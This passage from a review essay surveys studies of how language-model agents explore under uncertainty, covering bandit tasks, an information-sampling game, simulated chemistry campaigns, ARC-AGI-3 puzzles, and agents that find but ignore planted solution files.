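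The wording of the instruction also matters. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 to maximise their reward either by "pulling the arm with the highest probability of success" or by "finding out which arm has the highest probability of success". With the first wording, the models often settled early on a poor arm. The second reduced their regret considerably, and with it GPT-4 came close to UCB and Thompson sampling when the gap between two arms was at least 0.4, but not when it was 0.2. Both prompts describe the same game and give the agent the same information about the odds, so the difference in behaviour must come from what each prompt asks for, as we would expect if the models were following a learned routine.

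During the same period, some researchers stopped trying to get the model to handle its own uncertainty and added an outside estimate instead. In *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024) found that language-model agents using Thompson sampling with such estimates did better than a greedy one. This is a good reason to build agents this way, but their exploration comes from the algorithm around the model.

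### Sticking with one of two equal arms

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, simplified the game to two planets where a space explorer might find gold. They ran DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 through 200 games of 100 trials in each of two conditions. In the first, both planets yielded gold 25% of the time. In the second, one yielded gold 75% of the time and the other 25%.

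When the two planets were equally good, the average share of choices was often near 50–50, but this was because some games went almost entirely to one planet and some to the other. At the least random setting, DeepSeek chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of its games, Gemini-2.5 in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. The models nearly always started with planet X, and an early win there could keep them on it. After a failed trip, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 9%.

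Sticking with one planet did not reduce the models' rewards, because both planets were equally good, but that information was not available to the models. A planet's failing three times in four gives little reason to stop trying the other one. When one planet was better, the models found it quickly, chose it on at least 95% of trials at the least random setting, and rarely went back to check the other.

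Raising the temperature setting mostly produced only a little more switching, even though it makes a model's choice of each token more random and so should produce at least random exploration. The exception was Gemini-2.5, which switched after 51% of its losses at the highest temperature with unequal planets, and its winnings fell from about 74 to 50 per game. This added randomness does not depend on what the agent already knows, so it is a poor substitute for exploration.

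To explain the pattern, Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning model in which each result moves the estimated value *V* of the chosen planet a fraction *A* of the way towards the reward *r*:

*V* ← *V* + *A*(*r* − *V*)

A second parameter sets how reliably the agent picks the planet with the higher value. The fits gave slow learning and choices almost as deterministic as the fitting procedure allowed. But this learning model has no term for uncertainty, so it could not have detected directed exploration. The near-limit estimates may also mean that the language models were repeating earlier choices rather than choosing by value. The prompt encouraged repetition because it was a growing list of sentences, most of which named the same planet.

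The models had to answer with a single token and could not reason first, so the study is a fair test of their immediate inclinations but only weak evidence of how a reasoning agent behaves.

### What happens when the arms have names

The arms in a textbook bandit are just numbers, but a prompt has to name them, and names carry associations. Austin and colleagues tested how much a model's exploration depends on these names. They gave three models, Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, ten turns with three arms that gave 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main comparison the rewards had no noise, so a single try revealed an arm's exact value, though the prompt left this out.

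The researchers used four kinds of label. The first, a control, was random strings such as "f4tjo5". The second ranked the arms as "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward". The third used words of praise or abuse, such as "excellent" and "awful". The fourth drew on everyday knowledge. In a farming story the arms were fields with names such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert", and in a shopping story they were clothes that did or did not suit the customer's weather. The researchers gave the attractive label to the best arm in helpful games and to the worst arm in misleading ones.

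They normalised regret so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB1, which is not given the labels, scores 0.15, the same as an agent that tries each arm once and then stays with the best one. Such an agent loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 points compared with always choosing the best arm, and the maximum loss over ten turns is 10 × 50 = 500 points, so its normalised regret is 75/500 = 0.15.

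| Normalised regret | Random strings | Rank labels, helpful | Rank labels, misleading | Praise and abuse, misleading | Everyday knowledge, misleading: fields / clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 | 0.29–0.34 | 0.28 / 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.51–0.90 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.56 |
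| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 |

*Ranges cover the stories in which the researchers used each kind of label.*

When the arms were named with random strings, Qwen and Gemini behaved almost exactly like UCB1, which on its own would be respectable evidence of exploration. With helpful rank labels, Qwen did even better, but only because it often went straight to the arm called "Highest Reward" and stayed there. In the plain bandit story, it never tried another arm. The same behaviour does very badly when the worst arm has that label. A good score on a task with sensible names is therefore weak evidence that the agent can explore.

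It is tempting to conclude that Qwen has no represented uncertainty and only reacts to words. I would not go that far,

 a Bayesian statistician might reply, because a label is evidence too. Someone who trusts a button marked "Highest Reward" has little uncertainty left and no reason to press the others. The first payout of 25 doesn't expose the error, since nobody has told the agent that 75 is possible. On this reading, the models weigh the possibilities but start from a bad assumption about what labels mean. The prompt does state that the average payouts are unknown, which ought to make a careful reader less trusting, but the objection stands for the rank labels.

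It works less well for the clothes. Austin and colleagues reproduce Gemini's reasoning in one misleading game, where the customer lived in a cold climate but the best arm was the tank top. After six turns the model had chosen a midweight T-shirt four times, for 50 points each, and a flannel shirt twice, for 25. It had never tried the tank top, which it called "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. It chose the T-shirt again on the seventh turn, then went back to the flannel shirt on the eighth, arguing that the low average rested on only two trials and that flannel suited the weather better. Then it returned to the T-shirt and again dismissed the tank top.

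Refusing to try the tank top could be defended. Suppose it would yield either 75 points or none. With four turns left, a success would gain 25 points on each turn, or 100 in all, and a failure would lose 50 points once. The gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in three, and a sceptic about tank tops in winter could put it lower. The return to flannel is harder to defend. The model appealed to a small sample, which is the right sort of reason for exploring, but applied it to an option with two identical disappointing results instead of one it had never tried. The flannel shirt's failure was also evidence that warmth did not determine the rewards in this game, so an agent that updated its assumptions would have become more interested in the tank top.

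Of the three models, Gemini was nevertheless the least influenced by the labels. It usually tried all three arms within the first three turns, whatever their names, and then settled on the best. With three arms, it had trouble mainly with the clothes. With five arms, the labels influenced it more, and misleading rank labels in the plain bandit story raised its regret to 0.60. On average it tried fewer than three of the five.

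Gemini's advantage may come more from the test conditions than from the model. It had no limit on its reasoning, while the researchers limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of thinking. Model size also matters, since Qwen3-8B tried an average of only 1.6 of the three arms even when their names were random strings, while the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions tried all three. Each figure in the main comparison is based on only ten games, so small differences mean little, but a jump from 0.15 to 0.9 is unlikely to be due to chance.

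Walker and colleagues describe how neuroscientists expect a representation of uncertainty to stay the same when only irrelevant features change. Renaming the arms tests this. Qwen and OLMo fail the test, and Gemini passes in most versions. The failures do not show why Qwen and OLMo explored when the arms were named with random strings. The models could have tracked which arms remained unknown, and the meaningful labels could then have overridden this. They could equally have followed a routine for problems that look like textbook bandits, which the meaningful labels did not trigger.

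Instructions also changed how much the agents explored. In the plain bandit story with helpful rank labels, Qwen tried one arm per game. A warning that names might mislead raised this to two, and an added instruction to explore raised it to all three. With misleading labels, the warning and instruction together cut Qwen's regret from 0.79 to about 0.25. But the instruction also made agents explore unnecessarily. When the labels were words of praise and abuse, Gemini already tried every arm once without being told to explore. When told to, it chose inferior arms more often, and its regret in the plain bandit story rose from 0.15 to as much as 0.18.

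### Why a loss makes a model look elsewhere

Austin and colleagues also ran the game with payouts of −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the arms were the same as before, so the change made no important difference to UCB1, but the language models explored much more. With misleading rank labels, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 in the plain bandit story and from 0.90 to 0.15 in the clothing story, where OLMo's fell from 1.00 to 0.38. Even with helpful labels, Qwen now tried the other arms first, whereas before it had gone straight to the best one.

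A further experiment separated the sign of the payout from its size. The researchers forced the model to start with the attractively labeled arm, set the payout somewhere between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then switched arms. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch after a negative payout than after a positive one. The size of the payout had no clear effect. Gemini showed this sensitivity to the sign only with the clothes.

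The agent has the same information about the other arms whether the first payout is 1 or −1, so uncertainty alone can't account for the difference. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the usual scale of rewards from their training text, where a negative number is a sign that something has gone wrong.

A greedy agent that assumes every untried arm is worth zero can produce this behaviour too. It stays with the first arm if that arm pays 1 and leaves if it pays −1. If the three arms pay −25, −50 and −75, it tries all of them and then settles on the one that pays −25. It appears to explore carefully, but it keeps no record of how uncertain any arm's value is. Programmers use this technique deliberately and call it optimistic initial values.

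An agent that does weigh possibilities could also assume that most arms give rewards near zero. It would then have reason to try another arm after a loss and stay put after a win. So the experiment doesn't rule out represented uncertainty, but it does show that frequent switching isn't evidence for it, because much of that switching follows a negative reward.

### Newer models and larger searches

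A model can try three or five arms by rote. When there are thousands, it has to decide which unfamiliar options to try, and knowledge about them helps. Harris and Slivkins asked language models to propose a short list of candidates from large sets of films, paper titles and answers to philosophical questions. The models contributed a sense of which options were plausible, and a standard bandit algorithm then chose among the candidates while tracking uncertainty. The short lists were far better than those from methods without a language model.

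*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested language models in a game where players combine elements to invent new ones. It reports that most models chose elements based on how uncertain the elements were. Unlike people, these models almost ignored whether an element would open up many further combinations. OpenAI's o1 considered both. This is one of the few results in which language models seem to favor uncertain options, but raising the temperature strengthened the effect, even though a higher temperature gives a model no new information about what is uncertain. It may simply make the model repeat itself less, and so choose neglected elements more often.

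The most detailed evidence on recent models comes from simulated laboratory work. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, on seven datasets on subjects such as proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts. In each round, the model read the results so far and proposed a batch of new experiments, and a lookup table supplied the outcomes.

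Akke and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model that gave every candidate a predicted value and an uncertainty. They then used a regression, similar to Gershman's for two arms, to estimate how strongly each agent sought value or uncertainty. When tested on known algorithms, the method correctly identified a UCB rule as uncertainty-seeking and a greedy rule as indifferent to uncertainty. The language models chose less uncertain candidates than any of the statistical policies did. Without reasoning, they avoided uncertain candidates at least as much as directed evolution, a method that takes the best candidate so far and randomly changes one feature. With reasoning, they covered even less of the search space.

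Yet references to exploring appeared in 92% of the reasoning models' written reasoning. Another language model rated how strongly each passage expressed an intention to explore, and the researchers compared the ratings with what the agent did next. The ratings had zero correlation with two measures of how unusual the chosen candidates were and a weak positive correlation with a measure of how much new ground the candidates covered. So written reasoning about exploring is poor evidence that a model is exploring.

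Akke and colleagues think the models sincerely intend to explore but lack the ability. They call the models "context-sticky" because they propose variations on whatever is already in the context. When the researchers removed the history of past experiments from the context, the models explored again. This result fits stickiness well, and stickiness would also explain why the models in the two-planet game kept naming the same planet. Uncertainty explains the result poorly, because an agent normally needs the history to know which options it has neglected.

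This analysis uses the statistical model's uncertainty, which may differ from the language model's. A language model that knows some chemistry may be confident about a catalyst nobody has tried in the experiment, and then it has no reason to test it. But knowledge of chemistry does not obviously explain why the language model's proposals clustered around past candidates more closely than those of every statistical policy except directed evolution.

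Akke and colleagues used the models' written reasoning to estimate the probability that each model assigned to each ingredient being in the best candidate. These estimates correlated fairly well with the experiments the model proposed (0.76). They also changed as results came in, though by too much, especially after the first batch. The agents therefore seem to keep something like weights on the possibilities and to use them when picking likely winners, but they do not also choose experiments because the outcomes are uncertain.

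With a tool that reported each candidate's uncertainty, the agent's stated intentions to explore now had some relation to what it did, but its proposals were no more novel than those of a greedy algorithm using the same statistics.

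## Do agents gather the observations that would settle the question?

Guiomar and colleagues gave people and language models a game with four buttons, A to D, that each show red or green when pressed. One button, chosen at random, shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. The player presses one button per round for between 2 and 15 rounds, then names the biased one, and gains 100 points if correct or loses 100 if wrong. Unlike in a bandit, the presses themselves earn nothing, so the only reason to prefer one button to another is the information it might provide.

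The game also hides up to three of the buttons at random on every round. Forty-six people each played 100 games on a screen. The language models played a text version, with at least 1,400 games for each model and setting.

### Why the best press is often a repeat

At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. A red result multiplies the odds that its button is the biased one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After one red from A, the probability that A is the biased button is 37.5%, and the probability for each of the others is about 21%.

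It might seem natural to try a different button next. But if a button has probability *p* of being the biased one, the expected information gain from pressing it is

*h*(0.5 + 0.4*p*) − *p* *h*(0.9) − (1 − *p*)

bits, where *h*(*q*) is the entropy of an event with probability *q*. This comes to about 0.13 bits for A and 0.09 for any other button. Pressing A again is better because it tests the leading hypothesis, and a green would count heavily against it.

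Guiomar and colleagues calculated the best possible strategy by working backwards from the final guess through all 490,314 possible tallies of reds and greens. A player using it names the right button 41.7% of the time after two presses and 83.4% after 15, with an average of 67.8% over all game lengths. Always pressing the available button that is most likely to be biased does exactly as well. Whether this simpler rule is optimal depends on the game's parameters, but in the variants they checked it was never more than 0.23 percentage points below the optimum.

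Good sampling can therefore look like mere repetition. A player who presses a button again after it shows red, and moves on after it shows green, will often make the same choice as the perfect player. They differ when, for example, A has shown red four times and then green. The odds on A compared with an untouched button are then 1.8⁴/5 ≈ 2.1, so A is still the most likely candidate, at about 41%, and the perfect player presses it again.

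The hidden buttons separate the two more sharply, because a habit of repeating gives no guidance when the favourite isn't available, whereas a player with a weight on every button can choose the second most likely. Guiomar and colleagues scored each press as the probability of the chosen button divided by that of the most likely one available. Eight reasoning models averaged 0.67 at low reasoning effort and 0.75 at high effort. Random choice can also score well, averaging 0.67 after one red from A with all four buttons on offer. The rise with reasoning effort is therefore more informative than either average alone, and suggests that the models' presses came to depend more on the evidence. People followed the best rule more closely than the models did, especially when the favourite was hidden.

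### Good answers from poor samples

A player can lose this game by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from informative presses. To measure the two separately, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have found the biased button from each player's presses. The sampling loss is 67.8% minus that rate, and the inference loss is that rate minus the player's actual success rate.

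| Player | Success | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect player | 67.8% | 0 | 0 |
| People | about 61% | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Eight reasoning models, low effort | about 46% | about 8 points | about 14 points |
| The same models, high effort | about 60% | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Extended reasoning reduced the inference loss by 10.9 points and the sampling loss by only 3.0. Part of the difference is that the sampling loss was smaller to begin with, but reasoning still removed almost four-fifths of the inference loss and little more than a third of the sampling loss. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant for all but Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort. Several of the models did better than people at inference, though.

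At low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons as if it were choosing at random. The buttons it pressed had about a 25% probability of being the biased one throughout the game, and its sampling loss was 7.3 points, close to the average for the eight models. At high effort, its presses followed the evidence, and by the end of the 15-round games the button it pressed had, on average, a 61% probability of being the biased one. But its sampling loss over all games fell only to 6.4 points.

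Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. At its high reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning before each press and only 2,000 to 5,000 before the final answer. Attempts to press hidden buttons don't fully explain the models' poor performance either, because the gap between the two kinds of improvement remained when the researchers excluded games with such attempts.

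The models may identify the most likely button only when asked. The final question prompts them to tally the evidence, which a model that reasons at length can do. Choosing the next press requires the same tally, but the model isn't prompted to make it. If so, the agent may not maintain estimates of each button's probability between presses that it could act on.

But a model could weight the hypotheses perfectly and still choose its samples badly. Textbooks often recommend trying neglected options, which is sensible in many tasks but a mistake in this one. A model that followed this advice would have a high sampling loss even if it represented its uncertainty well. People may just like to test their favourite hypothesis, which happens to be the right policy here, though their advantage when the favourite was hidden suggests that they did more than that.

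Guiomar and colleagues fitted a behavioural model to each player's choices to separate some of these influences. One parameter measures the tendency to repeat the last press whatever it showed. This tendency was strongest in several of the weaker language models and usually shrank with reasoning. Another parameter lets early or late evidence count too much. This uneven memory explained 27% of the variation in sampling loss, compared with 8% for how strongly a language model's presses followed the evidence it remembered. So some of the bad presses probably come from a distorted memory of the evidence.

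Fine-tuning on human choices in psychology experiments did not help models play this game. The Centaur models, which other researchers had fine-tuned this way, performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models.

The game covers only some of the five behavioural tests. A model must press in every round and faces no penalty for pressing, so the game can't show whether it would stop once it knew the answer. The game mainly tests targeting, and the models only partly pass.

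### What the activations of gpt-oss-20b show

Guiomar and colleagues also looked for the evidence inside gpt-oss-20b. A language model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which each layer updates. The researchers recorded these while the model played 50 games at each of two effort levels, and averaged them over the last five tokens of its reasoning in each round. They then trained probes, which are simple regressions on the activations, to predict which button the model would choose. At the best layers, the probes explained more than 80% of the variance in held-out data, but probes trained at one effort level failed at the other.

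They then followed a single 15-round game. C showed red on its first four presses, but later presses favoured A, which became the more likely button in round 11. At high effort, the model's activations started close to their average for choosing C, moved away in round 12, passed near the average for B, and stayed near the average for A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed near the average for C to the end. The behavioural model had predicted both patterns.

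This is suggestive, but the probes decode the model's choice, not its uncertainty about that choice. A probe could still read "A" from the activations if the model had picked A at random. A test of represented uncertainty would need to distinguish a model that chose A with 45% confidence from one that chose it with 95% confidence.

The probe may also be partly detecting a letter that the model has just written. The model's reasoning tends to end with the letter it has chosen, and the researchers traced the example game in layer 1, near the input. Probes fail to transfer between the two effort levels, which is some evidence against this, but they might fail because the reasoning ends in different words at each level.

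The detailed trajectory comes from one game, and nobody changed the activations to test whether the choice would change too. Guiomar and colleagues describe the result as correlational.

In a 15-round game of this kind, the model's written reasoning at low effort noted that C had shown red twice, and the model answered C. At high effort, it counted every press, found that A had shown red on 3 of 4 and C on 5 of 7, and chose A because 75% is more than 71%. A was the right answer, and also the most probable one under Bayes' rule, at about 44% compared with 29% for C. But comparing shares of red ignores how much evidence there is. This method ranks a button that showed red on its only press above one that showed red on eight of nine presses, although the second is about 12 times as likely to be the biased one.

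### Experiments close to home

With four buttons, even a poor choice of press reveals something. Choosing badly matters more in the simulated laboratory work of Akke and colleagues, where an agent could run between 30 and 100 experiments and the largest dataset had 159,129 candidates. There, the models often wrote about exploring but stayed close to what they had already tried. To measure how strongly they sought value and uncertainty, the researchers assumed that an agent chooses candidate *x* with probability

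*P*(*x*) = exp(*Vμ*(*x*) + *Uσ*(*x*)) / Σ exp(*Vμ*(*y*) + *Uσ*(*y*))

*μ* is the value a separate statistical model predicts for a candidate and *σ* is the uncertainty of that prediction, both on standardised scales. The sum runs over a sample of the candidates the agent could have chosen. *V* and *U* are the weights that best fit the agent's choices. A high *V* means the agent favours candidates with high predicted values, and a high *U* means it favours candidates whose predictions are uncertain.

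With full chemical names in the prompt, the reasoning models had a *U* of about −3. If two candidates have the same predicted value but one is more uncertain by one standard unit, an agent with this *U* is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely to choose the more certain one as the other.

The negative *U* shows that uncertainty wasn't drawing the agents towards candidates, but it doesn't show that they disliked uncertainty. The statistical model's uncertainty grows with distance from the candidates already tested, so an agent that only makes small changes to a familiar recipe will have a negative *U* without estimating uncertainty at all.

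The agent often writes about exploring but explores little, partly because the changes it plans are too small. It does carry out the plans it writes down. A typical exploratory hypothesis was that some untested ingredient might go well with another, and in 94% of such cases, the model then used at least one of the ingredients it had mentioned. But a recipe with one new ingredient and several old ones is still close to the previous recipe.

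In some cases a model identified an important unknown but did not test it. One dataset concerned ligands, molecules that bind to a metal catalyst and alter how it works. The best ligand was the obscure CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 used it in only 5.6% of its chosen experiments when the prompt gave chemical names, but in 48.5% when the researchers disguised the same problem with words for things such as cars and birds. It used X-Phos, a much better-known ligand, in 63.3% of experiments with the chemical names and 12.3% with the disguised ones. Its reasoning described CgMe-PPh as unknown and risky, and often also as possibly valuable to explore, but the model usually did not use it.

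A chemist might reasonably favor X-Phos at first. But each campaign allowed 50 experiments, so trying CgMe-PPh once would have used 2% of them. In a fifth of its campaigns with chemical names, GPT-5.4 never mentioned CgMe-PPh.

Akke and colleagues also asked whether the models' stated beliefs became less definite where data were scarce. They had used a second language model to estimate ingredient probabilities from the written reasoning, and the spread of these probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.1 with a statistical measure of uncertainty. One would expect a stronger correlation if the agents had kept graded uncertainty about each ingredient. However, the true relationship could be stronger, because the estimates depend on the second model's reading of the text and leave out interactions between ingredients.

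The agents that explored more after the history was removed from their prompt still had a statistical tool. It had been fitted to all the results and could recommend uncertain candidates. The researchers had also removed the tool's filters, which had let agents exclude unwanted candidates. Some of the exploration must therefore have come from the tool.

A follow-up experiment with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied the history and the filters separately. Removing the history accounted for most of the increase in the proposals' novelty, while removing only the filters had little effect. This supports the context explanation, although the proposals still moved only about a third of the way towards the novelty of those from an uncertainty-seeking algorithm.

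Telling the models to explore had little effect. Akke and colleagues added a sentence asking the models to consider every candidate and to think about reducing uncertainty for later rounds. This made the models slightly less averse to uncertain candidates in the disguised version, but it had no significant effect on how novel or rare their choices were, or on how much of the candidate space they covered. A similar instruction can make a model try every arm of a three-armed bandit, but with thousands of candidates the agent needs to know where the gaps in its observations are, and an instruction to explore can't provide that information.

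### Worlds without instructions

Unlike in the button game and the laboratory, the agent isn't told what it is looking for in ARC-AGI-3, a set of video-game-like puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). With no instructions, it has to find out what the keys do and how to win by acting and watching what changes, then use what it has learned on later, harder levels.

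Agents score higher by finishing levels in fewer actions. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a cap for agents that need far fewer actions than people. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Only actions in the game count, so reasoning doesn't lower the score. The designers also rejected any level that a random player could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, so an agent can't do well by acting at random.

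Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time to set the human standard. The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished it. The benchmark for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so a score of 100% means matching a fairly typical successful player, not a typical player overall.

At launch in March 2026, the best models scored less than 1%. Scores have since risen greatly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) report the September results, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December results.

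| Date (2026) | System | Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Minimal | 0.5% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Minimal | 0.4% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | Minimal | 0.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| December | Tufa Labs' competition winner | Its own, running offline | 72.56% |
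| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's adapter | 100% |

A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. In March, the model received a short prompt and a copy of its previous reply. September's standard harness also lets the model choose which notes to carry forward, so some of the rise since March may be due to better note-taking. Changing the harness raised the same model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built for such games. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

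An agent that never tested its surroundings could not discover the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game, and one that kept testing after discovering them would waste actions and lose points. The latest scores rule out both of these simple habits, so the agents must switch from testing to acting at about the right time. ARC-AGI-3 is also a good test of transfer, because its designers made the games unlike existing video games and kept most of them private.

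But we can't tell from the score which actions were probes or what the agent hoped to learn from them. The score covers both exploring and carrying out a plan, so an efficient solution could make up for clumsy probing. The test also doesn't vary the evidence while keeping the rest of the game the same, as the experiments with apes did.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, reproduces ARC Prize's posts about Astra's notes. In one game, Astra recorded the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and matched operations to controls. ARC Prize describes these notes as a compact symbolic model of the game and says that Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of levels. Marcus considers the achievement impressive but asks how robust it is and how the system works.

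These notes are good evidence that Astra records how the game works and uses that record. They would be better evidence of represented uncertainty if they listed open possibilities, such as two things a switch might do, and Astra then chose the action that would show which was correct. The quoted notes record what Astra had worked out, but they don't show how it decided what to try.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper from November 2026, argues that current agents do not explore out of curiosity, because they vary how they sample from a fixed distribution instead of improving a model of their surroundings. The paper proposes calling a system curious only if it keeps such a model throughout the task, updates it from what happens and uses it to choose its actions. In open-ended settings, the agent would also have to decide for itself what to try to predict.

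The paper's general conclusion is hard to reconcile with Astra's results. Random variation around a fixed habit would take far too many actions to explain them, and Astra's notes look like a model of the game that persists and changes during play. It remains uncertain whether that model drives the choice of probes, which is the requirement that matters most for represented uncertainty.

Some developers have built that link outside the language model. *OPINE-World* (2026) observes that earlier successful systems for ARC-AGI-3 lacked a formal method for choosing informative actions. Its system adds one, using a model of the game that combines language, probabilities and program code to guide both exploration and revision. This greatly improved the performance of a fairly weak language model. But, as with a bandit algorithm wrapped around a language model, the result gives little evidence about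 what the language model represents on its own.

Comparing agents with people could show whether they probe for similar reasons or only take a similar number of actions. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collects recordings of people thinking aloud while they play ARC-AGI-3 games, for comparison with public records of language models playing the same games. Earlier collections had no think-aloud reports from people discovering both the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar world.

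### Finding the answer and ignoring it

Agents that write software or operate apps also inspect their surroundings before acting. They list the files in a folder, read the documentation and check the state of the system. This looks like a search for missing information, and it often succeeds. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the information makes any difference by placing the complete solution to the task where the agent was likely to come across it.

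In two of the three benchmarks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, where agents handle everyday tasks such as managing email, it was an extra command listed in the help text. The researchers counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's context and how often the agent then did anything with it, even if it only opened the file.

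| Benchmark | Solution appeared in the context | Agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | More than 90% | At most 6.3% |

*The ranges cover three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned Command A Reasoning.*

The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld. In 97.5% of its runs, it saw help text stating that a command would return the complete solution, but it used that command in only 0.5%.

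Under the value-of-information rule for looking into boxes, this omission loses a lot of expected value. Without the hidden solution, gpt-oss-120b completed about 40% of the AppWorld tasks. One extra command would have made success nearly certain, so its expected value was about 60% of the value of the task. Skipping the command would make sense only if the agent were extremely confident in its own plan.

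An agent may ignore a ready-made answer because it has learned that using one is cheating, rather than because it lacks curiosity. This may account for some of the AppWorld result, where the help text explicitly described what the command did.

On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues gave some agents a special tool for editing files in addition to the ordinary command line. These agents repaired more software, but in every configuration tested they were less likely to open the solution after coming across it. Reluctance to cheat doesn't explain this difference, since an editing tool should not make an agent more reluctant. The researchers suggest that agents with such a tool go straight to editing instead of examining their surroundings first.

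One of these agents had not encountered the editing tool during its fine-tuning, yet the tool still made it less likely to open the solution, so this effect may come from earlier training. Agents that did open the solution usually did so in the first quarter of the run, with or without the tool, so the tool seems to stop agents from opening the solution rather than delay them.

More reasoning helped on Terminal-Bench but made almost no difference on AppWorld. When gpt-oss-120b came across a solution on Terminal-Bench, it followed up 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% of the time at high effort. Instructions to investigate helped too, and the one that worked best on the modified tasks also gave the best results on the original ones.

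One version of Command A Reasoning was fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld with the hidden solution, the AppWorld-trained version completed more tasks on its first attempt (44.2%, compared with 34.5% for the other version) but used the solution less often (3.7%, compared with 6.3%). With ten attempts at each task, it solved fewer tasks than the other version (65.8%, compared with 69.0%). This is what one would expect if narrow training had strengthened a routine that usually works and made the agent less responsive to anything outside it.

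Reading the help text is therefore weak evidence that an agent is uncertain about how to proceed. The agent may do it as a routine first step and notice only the kind of information it expects. The three models are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, which may respond more flexibly. The method would work equally well with stronger agents, and giving the file a less suggestive name would help distinguish indifference from honesty.

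### Training agents to probe selectively

An agent that probes by routine may do worse if it is made to probe more. *Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) tested three sizes of a Qwen model, each trained by four methods, on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone. Adding exploration without teaching the agents when to use it lowered the score in eight of the 12 cases. For example, the score of the 8-billion-parameter model trained by a method called LAMER fell from 61.0 to 57.3.

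Hua and colleagues therefore trained agents to explore only when it was likely to help. Their agents write down what they want to find out and keep a running summary of what they have seen. During training, a separate model estimates how useful this summary is for completing the task, both as it stands and with the next observation added. The reward is the larger of

*q*(current notes) and *γ*² *q*(current notes + new observation)

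where *q* is the estimated usefulness and *γ* is a number a little below 1. The factor *γ*² acts as the price of looking. If *γ* is 0.9, for instance, it equals 0.81, and the observation has to make the notes at least 23% more useful before the second term becomes the larger one. An agent that already has what it needs gains nothing by looking again.

The method does not reward exploration whenever the model's choice of action is unpredictable. According to the paper, an agent can hesitate between two actions that would both reveal nothing new, so the entropy of its choice is a poor guide to what it would learn.

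The trained agents outperformed those from existing methods by 20% to 60% on shopping, household and phone tasks, and the researchers report that they explored selectively in unfamiliar situations without further training. The model that estimates usefulness supplies rewards only during training, so afterwards the agent has to recognise for itself when another observation would help. It might do this by keeping track of what it still doesn't know, or by recognising the kinds of screen on which looking around had helped before. Higher scores on new tasks make it less likely that the agent relies on a narrow set of memorised screens, but they don't show whether it responds to a general cue for unfamiliarity or estimates which particular facts are missing.

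## Do models look things up when, and only when, they lack the answer?

Running a web search is the closest thing a language-model agent does to an ape looking into the tube. A search takes time and money, and it is worth running only if the agent lacks the answer. Experimenters cannot control what a model knows the way they control what an ape sees, because nobody can list everything the model learned in training. But they can ask about news that appeared after training ended, which corresponds to food hidden behind the screen, and about textbook facts, which correspond to food the ape watched going in. A selective model would search for the news and answer the textbook questions directly.

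### News and textbook facts

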